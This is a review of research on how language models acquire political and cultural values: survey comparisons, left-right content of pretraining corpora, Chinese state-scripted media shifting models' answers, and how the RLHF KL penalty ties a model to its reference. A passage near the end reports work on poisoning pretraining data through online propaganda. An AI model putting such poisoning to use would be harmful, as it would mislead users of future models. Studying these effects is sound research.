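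Few studies isolate gender, but two recent ones found that models' values were slightly closer to women's than to men's, even though men wrote most of the text on the sites that researchers have surveyed. In the European study, nine of the ten models gave answers closer to women's than to men's. The average gap was about a tenth of a point on a scale from 0 to 10. Zhang and colleagues also found that four models' answers to parts of the World Values Survey were slightly closer to women's.

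Wightman and colleagues suggest that the questions on gay rights and gender equality may explain the gap. If women are more likely than men to support equal rights, an assistant trained to support them will give answers slightly closer to women's, regardless of who wrote its training text.

A male skew is easier to find in the characters that models invent. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, asked 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States who usually does each of 22 jobs and household tasks. Eight models answered the same questions and mostly agreed with the local respondents. The researchers then asked the models, without mentioning gender, to write scripts and other media about a person doing each task. On a scale from −2 for male to +2 for female, the results shifted by 0.72 towards male, to roughly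 the three-to-one ratio of men to women found in studies of film and television.

The shift was clear in Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba, but small and statistically uncertain for English prompts with a character from outside the United States. The shift also varies by task and model. *The Personality Trap* (2026) asked models to invent people to fit personality test results. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented mostly women, and two Llama models invented mostly men. These experiments measure whom a model writes about, which is different from whose values it expresses.

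The evidence on whether models' values skew male is thin and, on the whole, points slightly the other way. Models could still have picked up subtler things, such as men's habits of argument or men's ideas of which topics deserve attention. Surveys with fixed answers are badly suited to finding these effects.

### Can a questionnaire measure a model?

Some models may give different answers when asked the same survey question again a minute later. People usually take a survey only once, but pollsters assume that most would answer similarly even a week later. In the European study, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer all 20 times on 77% of the questions, while DeepSeek V4 did so on only 15%.

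Small changes to the questionnaire can also change the results. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which models' answers changed with the prompt's language, the order of the questions, the answer options or the required format. Models' estimates of what other people think appear to be more stable. When Liu and colleagues reworded their prompts, the new estimates correlated above 0.96 with the originals. This is reassuring about models' descriptions of countries, but it is little evidence about their own opinions.

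Refusals also make models harder to compare. In the European study, Claude Opus 4.7 refused or gave an invalid answer 20.8% of the time, compared with 0.8% for Mistral Large. To compare all ten models on the same questions, the researchers dropped eight questions that at least one model never answered. Most of these were about controversial topics or particular institutions, so dropping them may make the models look more alike than they are.

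A model can also raise its overall score by avoiding extremes. Claude Opus 4.7, which had the highest score in the study (0.745), often chose the middle of the scale. If people's answers were spread evenly from 0 to 10, a model that always answered 5 would score 0.75, and one that always answered 10 would score 0.55. The gaps between social groups are more trustworthy than the overall scores, because the researchers checked whether some groups' tendency to give extreme answers explained the gaps and found that it mostly didn't.

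Some researchers avoid rating scales by making models choose between two options. Mazeika and colleagues collected such choices from 23 models over 500 possible outcomes and argued that the more capable models have coherent values. These values held up when the researchers reworded or translated the questions. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* uses thousands of forced choices to rank people, companies and countries by how much models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 favour them. The method avoids refusals and middle answers, but it produces a ranking even when a model has almost no preference.

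### The same choice in a different task

A model's forced choices may stay the same when the question is reworded but still change with the task. Trhlik and colleagues tested this using more than 1.2 million choices made by five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. One experiment asked which of two countries, from a set of 15, had, for example, cooler people, a more interesting culture or a higher life expectancy. The models made each choice in five settings: a plain question, a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video blog script. They could reason briefly before answering, and the researchers swapped the order of the options to check for position effects.

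For each model and trait, the researchers compared every pair of settings. The choices differed significantly in 37% of the 300 comparisons, even though the test left out answers that changed when the options were reordered. Changing the setting affected the choices far more than paraphrasing the question or changing the temperature did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five models, and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, was the least.

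Trhlik and colleagues found that, on matters of taste, all five models were more favourable than their average to the poorer countries of the Global South when writing a video script, and to the richer Global North when answering a plain question. Overall, the Mistral, Qwen and Claude models leaned towards the South on these matters. An earlier audit by Kerche and colleagues, based on 20.3 million plain comparisons, found that GPT-4o-mini systematically favoured the North. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that such audits measure models near the pro-North end of their range.

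In a second experiment, models chose between 50 outcomes, some involving human lives. The broad order of the categories stayed much the same across settings, but the rate at which a model exchanged one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47.

This is roughly what one would expect from a model that adjusts its predictions to the kind of writer the context suggests. People also write differently in school essays than on Reddit, and a video script is meant to express the user's opinions rather than the model's. Even so, a survey that asks every question in one plain format can't show how much a model's answers will vary in ordinary use.

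### Base models

Questionnaires work worst on base models, which may continue a survey question instead of answering it. Researchers can compare the probabilities a base model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, but those probabilities may reflect where correct answers usually appear in exams. If they are nearly even, the model will seem to agree with whichever group is most evenly divided, as the random model did with the over-65s in Leeds. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner warned against taking models' survey answers at face value, because apparent agreement with a group can have a simpler explanation.

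Summarization may be more informative, since base models do it more naturally. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (2026) examines summaries by an early version of GPT-3. The summaries sometimes shifted the values in the original texts towards American ones. This version predated extensive fine-tuning and safety training, so the corpus is a more plausible source of the shift than it would be for a current assistant.

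### Resemblance and cause

A survey comparison can't show whether a model's resemblance to a group comes from the corpus, the quality filter, the raters or the developer's written rules. Training data also probably includes the World Values Survey's questions and published results, which is one reason Wightman and colleagues used a different survey.

The countries whose values models match most closely are not always the ones whose people wrote the most training text. Sweden, Chile and Northern Ireland score high on similarity to models, though their people are unlikely to have written a large share of any major corpus. The high scores might come from values they share with people who did, or from a developer's decision to make its assistant tolerant and egalitarian.

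Qi and colleagues tested the cause more directly, using three stand-ins for a country's share of the training text. A country's number of internet users had no correlation with alignment. The percentage of people online didn't explain the effect of wealth, but a rating of internet freedom explained part of it. This is weak evidence for or against training text as the cause, because none of the three measures how much of the model's training text came from a country, and internet freedom is correlated with many other things, including the kinds of people a company can hire as raters. To separate these explanations, researchers need models that differ in their training text and as little else as possible.

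## Can a model's opinions be traced to its pretraining text?

Training models from scratch on corpora that differ only in their opinions is too expensive for most researchers, so they use cheaper methods. Some measure the opinions in a published corpus and check whether the model trained on it expresses similar ones. Others give an existing model extra text and measure how its answers change.

### Left and right in the training data

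Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined three families of models with public training data: Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They chose families whose datasets don't overlap, although all three include pages from Common Crawl. They took between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each dataset, leaving out the code and mathematics portions. They then used two language models, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

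| Dataset | Purpose | Left-leaning (%) | Right-leaning (%) | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 pretraining | 3.84 | 2.17 | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3 midtraining | 3.06 | 1.85 | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 pretraining | 3.13 | 1.38 | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 4.46 | 1.75 | 2.55 |
| SFT data | Olmo 3 post-training | 2.27 | 0.36 | 6.28 |
| DPO data | Olmo 3 post-training | 1.88 | 0.42 | 4.46 |

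At least 93% of the documents in every dataset were neutral, and most of those had nothing to do with politics. Among the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, and the gap was widest in the post-training data. Both groups covered many of the same subjects, such as climate change and China. But minority rights and affordable housing came up more often in left-leaning documents, while taxes, Christianity and gun laws came up more often in right-leaning ones.

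On news articles that people had already labelled, the two models identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true ratios may be higher. But political documents are so rare that if the models mislabelled just 1% of Dolma 3's neutral documents as political, those errors would make up about a sixth of all the documents they flagged. The instructions also described "left" and "right" in American terms, as Democratic and Republican viewpoints, so a page by a European conservative who supports public healthcare might count as left-leaning.

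As a check, the researchers looked at the flagged documents from 94 popular American news sites. In the three datasets that record web addresses, 80% to 86% of these documents came from left-leaning outlets. However, 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) were left-leaning, so the check is weaker than it looks.

### Eight policy issues

To compare the text with the models, Ceron and colleagues used eight policy issues. GPT-5.4 mini judged whether each document supported or opposed each policy, and the researchers gave every dataset a score from −1 to 1:

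$$S = \frac{\text{supporting} - \text{opposing}}{\text{supporting} + \text{opposing}}$$

In the Pile, for example, 1,061 documents supported more environmental protection and 313 opposed it, for a score of 0.54. On free markets and deregulation, 611 were in favour and 1,680 against, for a score of −0.47.

The models responded to 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party, including one proposing free childcare for at least three days a week. The researchers gave each model 72 versions of every statement, 30 times each, and averaged the 2,160 answers to each statement into a similar score. They calculated Pearson's *r* between the model's scores and the dataset's, which is 1 when the two rise and fall exactly in line and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

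| Model | Dataset | *r* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 base | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 base | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Olmo 3 after SFT | SFT data | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 after DPO | DPO data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | DPO data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon 2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

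The average is 0.88, but five of the seven pairs involve Olmo 3, so this is mostly a result about one family.

Olmo 3 leaned the same way on each issue from the base model through SFT and DPO, and only the strength of its stances changed. The post-training data contained less political text than the pretraining data but was more one-sided. The SFT data had a significantly stronger stance than the pretraining data as a whole on five of the eight issues, and the DPO data did on three. The researchers conclude that the match between text and model is already present after pretraining and grows only a little afterwards. That growth, from 0.91 to 0.96, is too small to interpret because the confidence intervals overlap almost completely.

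The base models' answers were also weak. Olmo 3's base model and Falcon 2 each had no statistically significant stance on two of the eight issues, and Pythia had none on four. Pythia's interval is so wide because it gave many invalid answers. Since *r* ignores the strength of the scores, a base model that leans only slightly in the right directions can get as high a correlation as an assistant that answers firmly. The *r* of 0.92 for Olmo 3's base model therefore doesn't mean that its positions were as strong as those in its corpus.

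### What the correlation can support

Support is the left-wing position on four of the eight issues, such as environmental protection, and the right-wing position on the other four, such as limits on migration. If a corpus and a model both lean left on every issue, they both have positive scores on the first four and negative scores on the rest, which is enough to make the correlation high.

Suppose a corpus scores 0.5, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3 on the first four issues and −0.5, −0.3, −0.5 and −0.3 on the others. A model has the same signs, but it scores 0.3 wherever the corpus scores 0.5, and 0.5 wherever the corpus scores 0.3. Its stances are weakest exactly where the corpus's are strongest. Since both sets of scores average zero,

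$$r = \frac{\sum xy}{\sqrt{\sum x^2 \sum y^2}} = \frac{8 \times 0.15}{4 \times 0.25 + 4 \times 0.09} \approx 0.88$$

which happens to be the study's average.

The result is good evidence that these corpora and models lean in the same general direction, but weaker evidence that a model copies its corpus issue by issue. Law and order supports a closer match, since it had the weakest stance in most of the datasets and most of the models. Pythia counts against this, because it slightly favoured restricting migration while the Pile leaned slightly the other way.

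The correlation also can't identify which corpus a model learned from. The four pretraining datasets had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another. If Olmo 3's base model has a correlation of 0.92 with Dolma 3, and Dolma 3 has one of 0.956 with RefinedWeb, then the model's correlation with RefinedWeb must be at least

$$0.92 \times 0.956 - \sqrt{(1 - 0.92^2)(1 - 0.956^2)} \approx 0.76$$

although RefinedWeb was built for a different model. Many other things may have a similar pattern, including the opinions of the people who write and rate answers for developers.

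The corpora's developers filtered the web in different ways, but the resulting text leans the same way on all eight issues. The corpora differ in how strongly they lean. For example, the Pile and RefinedWeb differed significantly from Olmo 3's datasets on free markets and on openness in foreign policy.

### Court cases and C4

In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) used 32 questions instead of eight and compared models with people as well as text. The questions come from a survey of Americans about US Supreme Court cases, with at least 1,500 respondents per case. One case concerned whether states could ban in-person religious services during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Court sided with the churches, and 77.4% of Republicans but 29% of Democrats agreed.

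The researchers searched five corpora for documents containing keywords from each case. For a case about lethal injection, they found 206 documents in Dolma. They had Llama 3 70B rate how strongly each document supported the Court's decision. They also asked eight models the survey questions 30 times each.

Only two of the eight models, both early OLMo models, were trained on exactly the corpus under study. Their answers correlated with the stances in Dolma at 0.57 and 0.63, but did not correlate significantly with the opinions of the public, Democrats or Republicans. Squaring the correlations shows that the text can statistically account for about a third of the variation in one model's answers and two-fifths in the other's.

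Xu and colleagues also tested whether the differences between correlations could be due to chance. Llama 3 70B, for example, had a correlation of 0.53 with a corpus resembling its training data and 0.48 with Democrats. That difference wasn't statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish which of the two the model resembles more. The OLMo models matched the corpora more closely than they matched people, and that difference was significant.

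However, GPT-4o also passed this test. Although its training data is secret, it matched Dolma and two other public corpora significantly better than it matched people. These corpora may therefore be proxies for English-language web text in general. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, did not correlate significantly with any of the corpora tested for it, perhaps because it was also trained on text in other languages.

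A further problem is that Llama 3 70B graded the documents and was also one of the eight models under test. If its ratings of ambiguous documents lean toward its own opinions, the text will seem to match the opinions of Llama and of any similar model. On a sample of 80 documents, its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with human ones, which is decent but doesn't rule this out. The study by Ceron's team has a milder version of the problem, because its grader, GPT-5.4 mini, wasn't under test but was trained on similar text. Even two human annotators agreed only moderately on some issues, such as whether a document supported cuts in government spending.

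C4, Google's filtered web corpus, also leans left, though not on every subject. In *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026), Jaebeom You and colleagues used a language model to judge C4's text on 15 political topics from several simulated points of view. They found strong progressive leanings on gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion, but a fairly even balance on economic topics. Ceron's team, by contrast, found that all of its corpora leaned against free-market policies. The two studies used different corpora, topics and labels, so a corpus's economic leaning may depend a good deal on how researchers measure it.

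### Training on extra text

Adding to a model's training text lets researchers control what changes. In an early study, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) pretrained models further and measured their political leanings on social and economic questions. They then used the models to detect hate speech and misinformation. The models' leanings reinforced the polarization in their training text and affected what the models flagged as hateful or false.

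Feng's team measured leanings with the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports that fine-tuning can move a model's score considerably, but that the shifts don't differ between political and neutral text. A model whose score moves after training on partisan news might therefore have moved just as far after training on recipes. An experiment needs a comparison model trained on other text to show that the opinions in a text caused a change.

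### Chinese state media in the corpus

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) built such comparisons into the six studies in *State media control influences large language models*. They collected two kinds of what they call state-coordinated media. The first was 530,694 articles that Chinese newspapers had published from government scripts, some of them in commercial newspapers whose readers might not have suspected the source. The second was 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

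In study 1, the researchers looked for this text in the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public corpus made from Common Crawl. They compared documents by their five-word sequences. The threshold for a match was a similarity of 0.2, which is the similarity of two documents that each contain 500 different sequences and share 100 of them. More than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched at least one state-coordinated article. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. Among those that mentioned football or the weather, it was about the same as the overall rate.

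Human coders checked pairs of documents just above the threshold and judged that at least 85.6% of the pairs involved copying, from each other or from a common source. Many of the pages mixed different items, and some had only the standard phrases that Chinese officials use, so a match doesn't mean that someone reposted a whole article.

The researchers found 41 times as many matching documents as documents from Chinese Wikipedia. That ratio compares text copied anywhere on the web with pages on one website. When they used the same method to search CulturaX for text matching Wikipedia articles, the ratio fell to 12.

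CulturaX is a public corpus, and companies could have removed such text from their own training data, so Study 2 tested whether commercial models had memorized it. The researchers chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words, and checked whether its output closely matched the rest. The models did so for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, rates at least as high as for phrases typical of other Chinese web text. This suggests that the phrases were probably in the models' training data, but not that the models' answers favor the views those phrases express.

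### Scripted news and two control corpora

Study 3 tested whether the text changes a model's answers. The researchers further pretrained separate copies of Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen very little Chinese, on three collections of Chinese text. The first was news scripted by the government. The second was state-controlled news that the government had not scripted, matched to the first by topic, year and length. The third was ordinary web text from CulturaX. All the copies then received the same instruction-following training in English.

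GPT-4o compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a model without the extra pretraining. If the extra text made no difference, the copy's answer would be more favourable about half the time. After pretraining on 6,400 scripted articles, the copy's answer was more favourable almost 80% of the time. The other two collections also made the answers more favourable, but less so.

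In one of the researchers' examples, the original model and copies trained on 64,000 documents were asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. The original model answered yes, as did the copy trained on web text. The copy trained on unscripted state news answered no and described the political system as a hybrid. The copy trained on scripted news also answered no, and called China a democratic country.

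The three copies differed only in the extra text, so this is the best evidence that opinions in text can cause opinions in a model. Without the control collections, the 80% could have come from training on more Chinese text or more news.

The effect was strongest in Chinese and also appeared in other languages, especially those that share many written characters with it, such as Japanese. The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, but in both cases they trained the model on the Chinese articles last, just before instruction training. Text used late in training has more influence than text used earlier, and in ordinary pretraining the same articles would be scattered among billions of others. The study shows that scripted news can shift a model, but it doesn't measure how far such news has shifted any commercial model.

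### The same question in two languages

If commercial models learned from state-coordinated text in Chinese, they should be more favourable to China's government when asked in Chinese. In study 4, GPT-3.5 answered the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared each pair of answers, with one translated so that both were in the same language. They judged the answer originally in Chinese more favourable 75.3% of the time on questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, on other questions.

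With language models as judges, the figures for China were 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, and 68.8% and 88.2% for two sizes of Anthropic's Claude. Asking in Chinese also made several of the models' answers about Russia and North Korea more favourable, but it made no consistent difference for Britain or the United States.

Study 5 replaced the researchers' questions with ones that people had actually asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, in ChatGPT conversations and on two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The pattern was the same. People who use chatbots for homework or news can therefore encounter the difference without looking for it.

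These two studies can't establish that the state is responsible. Chinese speakers may write more favourably about China of their own accord, as people elsewhere often do about their own countries. Developers may also have put less effort into post-training in Chinese than in English.

### Thirty-seven countries

Study 6 compared countries with more and less press freedom. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries, such as Poland, Vietnam and Turkmenistan, that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. This excluded languages like Arabic, whose speakers live under many governments. Four models answered questions about each country's leaders and institutions in both English and the national language.

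Models tended to be more favourable to the governments of countries with little press freedom when asked in the national language than in English. For countries with the most press freedom, the language made little difference or shifted the answers slightly against the government. The results were similar when the researchers compared the national language with Spanish or Chinese instead of English. The researchers also asked about the United States and China in the 37 languages, and found that models weren't simply more positive about everything in the languages of less free countries.

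This result can be reconciled with *Clash of Languages*, which found no link between a model's answers in a language and the values its speakers report in surveys. Surveys measure what people privately think, or at least tell an interviewer, which in a country with strict censorship can be very different from the published text in a corpus. A model's answers about a particular president also depend more on local text than its answers about the importance of tradition do.

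A comparison of countries still can't rule out other causes, because countries with less press freedom may also differ in wealth, in how much their people write online and in how much attention developers give their languages. The case for state influence depends on the studies taken together. The first two show that the text is available and that commercial models were probably trained on it, the experiment with Llama shows that it can change answers, and the audits find the predicted pattern in models that people use. Patriotic writers alone could explain the audits about China, but they would not easily explain why the difference between languages shrinks as press freedom grows.

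### Current models

The original audits used models that are now several generations old. On a companion website, Waight and colleagues repeated some of the studies with newer ones. For *Model Audit*, they put 828 questions to nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. Every model described China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. Six language models judged the answers, so the result depends less on the quirks of any one judge.

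DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, had a surprisingly small gap. Its Chinese answers were more favourable to China than its English ones in only 59% of comparisons, because its English answers were already strongly favourable. *Cross-Model Audit* compared different models' answers in the same language and found DeepSeek V4 Pro the most favourable to China in both English and Chinese. Comparing one model's answers across languages can therefore miss a slant that is present in all of them.

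A slant that appears in every language could come from the corpus, post-training or Chinese regulation. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, found that a model's country of origin better predicted its slant on American governance and foreign policy. So the language of the training text is not the only influence on a model's slant.

*Cross-National Audit* found that the relationship with press freedom also held in the newer models. This time it left out questions that a model refused to answer, which were 33.6% of the questions for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 2.5% for GPT-5.5. Models probably refuse the most sensitive questions, so the DeepSeek results cover less sensitive questions.

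Newer and larger models also completed more of the state-coordinated phrases from memory. Some of this increase may come from changes in method. *Memorization Evidence* allowed newer models longer answers, told them to continue the text without comment, and counted a match anywhere in the answer. These changes were reasonable because newer models often add an introduction, but they also give a model more chances to match. The comparison between state-coordinated phrases and ordinary web text is more reliable because both were tested the same way.

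### Who wrote a scripted article?

When a commercial newspaper publishes a scripted article, a crawler saves it like any other news page. In CulturaX, 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest came from other sites, where people and companies had copied the text or reused its phrases. A developer who blocked every official Chinese site would still collect most of this material. Removing duplicates isn't enough either, since CulturaX had already been deduplicated.

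A government office whose text appears on many websites can carry as much weight in the training data as thousands of separate writers. Censorship increases that weight by removing other people's text. Suppose independent writers have published 760 pages about a country's leader, half favourable and half critical. If the government adds 240 favourable pages, the favourable share rises from 50% to 62%. If censors then delete half of the critical pages, it rises to 77%, although no independent writer has changed their mind. A model trained on the remaining pages will treat the leader's critics as a small minority.

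Criticism that people are too afraid to publish is missing from the corpus, just as deleted pages are, and a search of the corpus can't find either. The researchers' match rates therefore measure only part of a government's influence.

Many independent newspapers add to the imbalance by charging for access or blocking crawlers, while state media are usually free to read because their owners want the largest possible audience. Many countries besides China have such media. State Media Monitor's *The World’s State and Public Media Database* (2026) covers 588 state and public media outlets in 168 jurisdictions and classifies 493 of them as controlled or captured by governments, ruling parties or allied interests.

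Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it publishes a lot, repeats the same wording, and uses a language that has little other text online and is spoken mainly in one country. An institution can have this influence without bad intentions. In a smaller study of official vaccine schedules, they found signs that public health agencies influence models in the same way, and most people would want a chatbot to repeat the official schedule.

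The researchers write in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that they have no evidence that governments had been trying to influence language models. The scripts were for newspaper readers. But governments and other groups now have a reason to write for models as well. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) concludes that propaganda posted in public discussions online could end up in pretraining data. The comments under a news story about traffic in Leeds might then include some from people who have never been there and only want future models to repeat what they say.

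## How does the KL penalty tie a model to its starting point?

A base model's leanings matter more because preference optimization can move the model only so far. In standard RLHF, the training software keeps a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, called the reference model, and penalises the new model for departing from it. The stronger this KL penalty, the closer the new model stays to its starting point.

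### The objective and its solution

Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model in training gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, π<sub>ref</sub>(y|x) for the reference model's probability, and *r(x, y)* for the reward model's score. RLHF looks for the π that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's answers. The second is β, a number the developer chooses, multiplied by the KL divergence, which also appeared in the pretraining loss. A large β heavily penalizes the model for moving away from the reference.

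This problem has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives *r* = β ln(π\*/π<sub>ref</sub>) + β ln *Z*, and substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Only the last term depends on π. As in pretraining, the KL divergence is lowest when the two distributions match, so the best possible model is π\*. Its probability for each answer is proportional to the reference probability times exp(*r*/β), though real training only approaches this solution.

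### Yes and no in Leeds

Suppose the reference model answers "yes" to closing the centre of Leeds 75% of the time and "no" 25% of the time, the same split that the prolific authors produced earlier. The odds of "no" against "yes" are 1 to 3. The reward and the penalty together multiply these odds by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the reward for "no" minus the reward for "yes".

| Extra reward for no | Share of no at β = 1 | Share of no at β = 0.1 |
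|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.11 | 27% | 50% |
| 1 | 48% | over 99.9% |
| 1.10 | 50% | over 99.9% |

The two answers are equally likely when Δ = β ln 3, or about 1.10β. When the rewards are equal, β makes no difference, so weakening the penalty doesn't help a minority answer that raters like exactly as much as the majority one. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) proves both results in general form.

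So the reference determines the odds between answers with equal rewards, but exact ties may be rare. They are common in mathematics, where a checker may give every correct solution a reward of 1, but a reward model trained on human ratings gives almost every answer a slightly different score. A small β magnifies these differences. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that at β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by more than 10<sup>43</sup>. At that setting, a little noise in the reward model could easily outweigh the 75%.

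Values of β are also hard to compare between developers, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the solution as dividing β by ten.

If the reference model gives an answer zero probability, no finite reward can raise it, since zero times anything is zero. Language models rarely assign exactly zero, but very small probabilities cause a similar problem. An answer with a probability of one in a million needs a reward advantage of 13.8β over everything else to reach 50%. Even if the reward model would score it that highly, training may never raise its probability, because the reward model only scores answers that the language model generates during training, and this one may never come up.

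### The starting point as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the solution has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(*r*/β) acts as the evidence, and the trained model is the posterior. The arithmetic is the same as when the phrase "my stall" changed the odds of who was writing. Here the prior odds for "no" are 1 to 3, and a reward gap of 1 at β = 1 multiplies them by *e*, about 2.72.

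On this reading, the penalty is there because, without it, the model would maximise the objective by giving all its probability to whichever answer scores best, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Korbak and colleagues cite experiments in translation, summarisation, dialogue and other tasks where maximising reward made text less fluent and more repetitive. They conclude that staying close to a target distribution explains RLHF's success better than reward maximisation does, since other methods that match a target distribution work well without using reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β, and doesn't explain why reward tends to rise in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training.

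Calling the reference a "prior" can make it sound better founded than it is. A prior normally represents what someone believes before seeing the evidence. A model trained on trillions of tokens is an excellent prior on what counts as fluent English, but its 75% on whether Leeds should close its centre mostly reflects that ten people wrote ten times as much as the other ninety. The KL penalty protects the grammar and the 75% in the same way, because both are probabilities of text.

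### When raters disagree with the writers

RLHF's reward models usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a reward gap of Δ between two answers means that a share 1/(1 + e<sup>−Δ</sup>) of raters prefer the higher-scoring one. A gap of 1 in favor of no means that 73% of raters prefer no, but at β = 1 the trained model says no only 48% of the time. For it to say no half the time, 75% of raters would have to prefer no, which would exactly offset the reference model's 75% probability of yes.

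Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call this an algorithmic bias because it remains even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly. Replacing the KL divergence with other measures from the same mathematical family doesn't remove the bias.

A smaller β causes the opposite problem. At β = 0.1, the model is as likely to answer no as yes when only 53% of raters prefer no, and when 73% prefer no, it almost never answers yes. A β of about 0.48 would make the model answer no 73% of the time on this question, but a different β would be needed if the raters' preferences or the reference model's probabilities were different. The model matches the raters on every question only if β is 1 and the reference model gives all answers equal probability, which no useful language model does.

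Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, where the reference is so lopsided that the raters' minority view vanishes. They generated pairs of answers with two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that the reference usually gave one answer in each pair nearly all the probability, while the reward model was much less lopsided. This is weaker evidence about opinions than it sounds, partly because the researchers suspect that answer length is responsible. Every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one. A view's probability is also the sum over all its possible wordings, so a lopsided split between two answers need not mean a lopsided split between the views they express.

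Their first remedy was to drop the reference model and reward the model for spreading its probability in proportion to the raters' preferences. With OPT-1.3B, this produced gibberish. The text's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable it is, was above 2,300, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. Most possible strings of tokens are meaningless, and the reward model had not learned to rule them all out.

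The researchers then applied the new rule only to answers whose probability under the reference model was above a threshold. This reduced the mismatch between the language model and the reward model by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B, and the text stayed readable. But the method still uses the reference model to determine which answers count as natural language. An unusual opinion, or an ordinary one in a dialect that is rare in the corpus, could fall below the threshold along with the gibberish.

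### Which model is the reference?

The KL penalty ties an assistant to a reference model, which is typically a snapshot from after SFT and before any reinforcement learning, rather than the base model itself, according to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026). If SFT has moved the Leeds answer from 75% yes to 60%, the penalty pulls the model toward 60%. The corpus still influences that number, but only through whatever SFT left in place, and how much that is has to be measured.

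Recent training recipes differ in whether they keep the penalty, and why. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to help with peer review, keeps a penalty towards its fine-tuned model with a coefficient of 0.1. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), on a model for catalytic materials, does the same to prevent damaged language, drifting formats and answers that exploit the reward. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), on a model for science and mathematics problems, drops both the penalty and the reference model because the two available graphics processors didn't have enough memory for two copies of the model. These are specialist systems, so they are poor evidence of how companies train the leading chatbots.

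Even without the penalty, training begins from the SFT model's weights, and a short run may not take the model far from them. Aryabhata 2 also limits how much each update can change the model, though many small updates can add up.

Some training methods keep a KL penalty but measure divergence from a different model. GRPO, a widely used method that scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt, originally used a fixed reference such as the SFT model. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that some variants use the current model instead. Its own experiments train models from scratch and penalise divergence from the snapshot that generated the latest answers. Removing this penalty made GRPO's errors grow when rewards were sparse, so the penalty helped to stabilise training. It couldn't preserve the opinions of any corpus, because those models had no pretraining.

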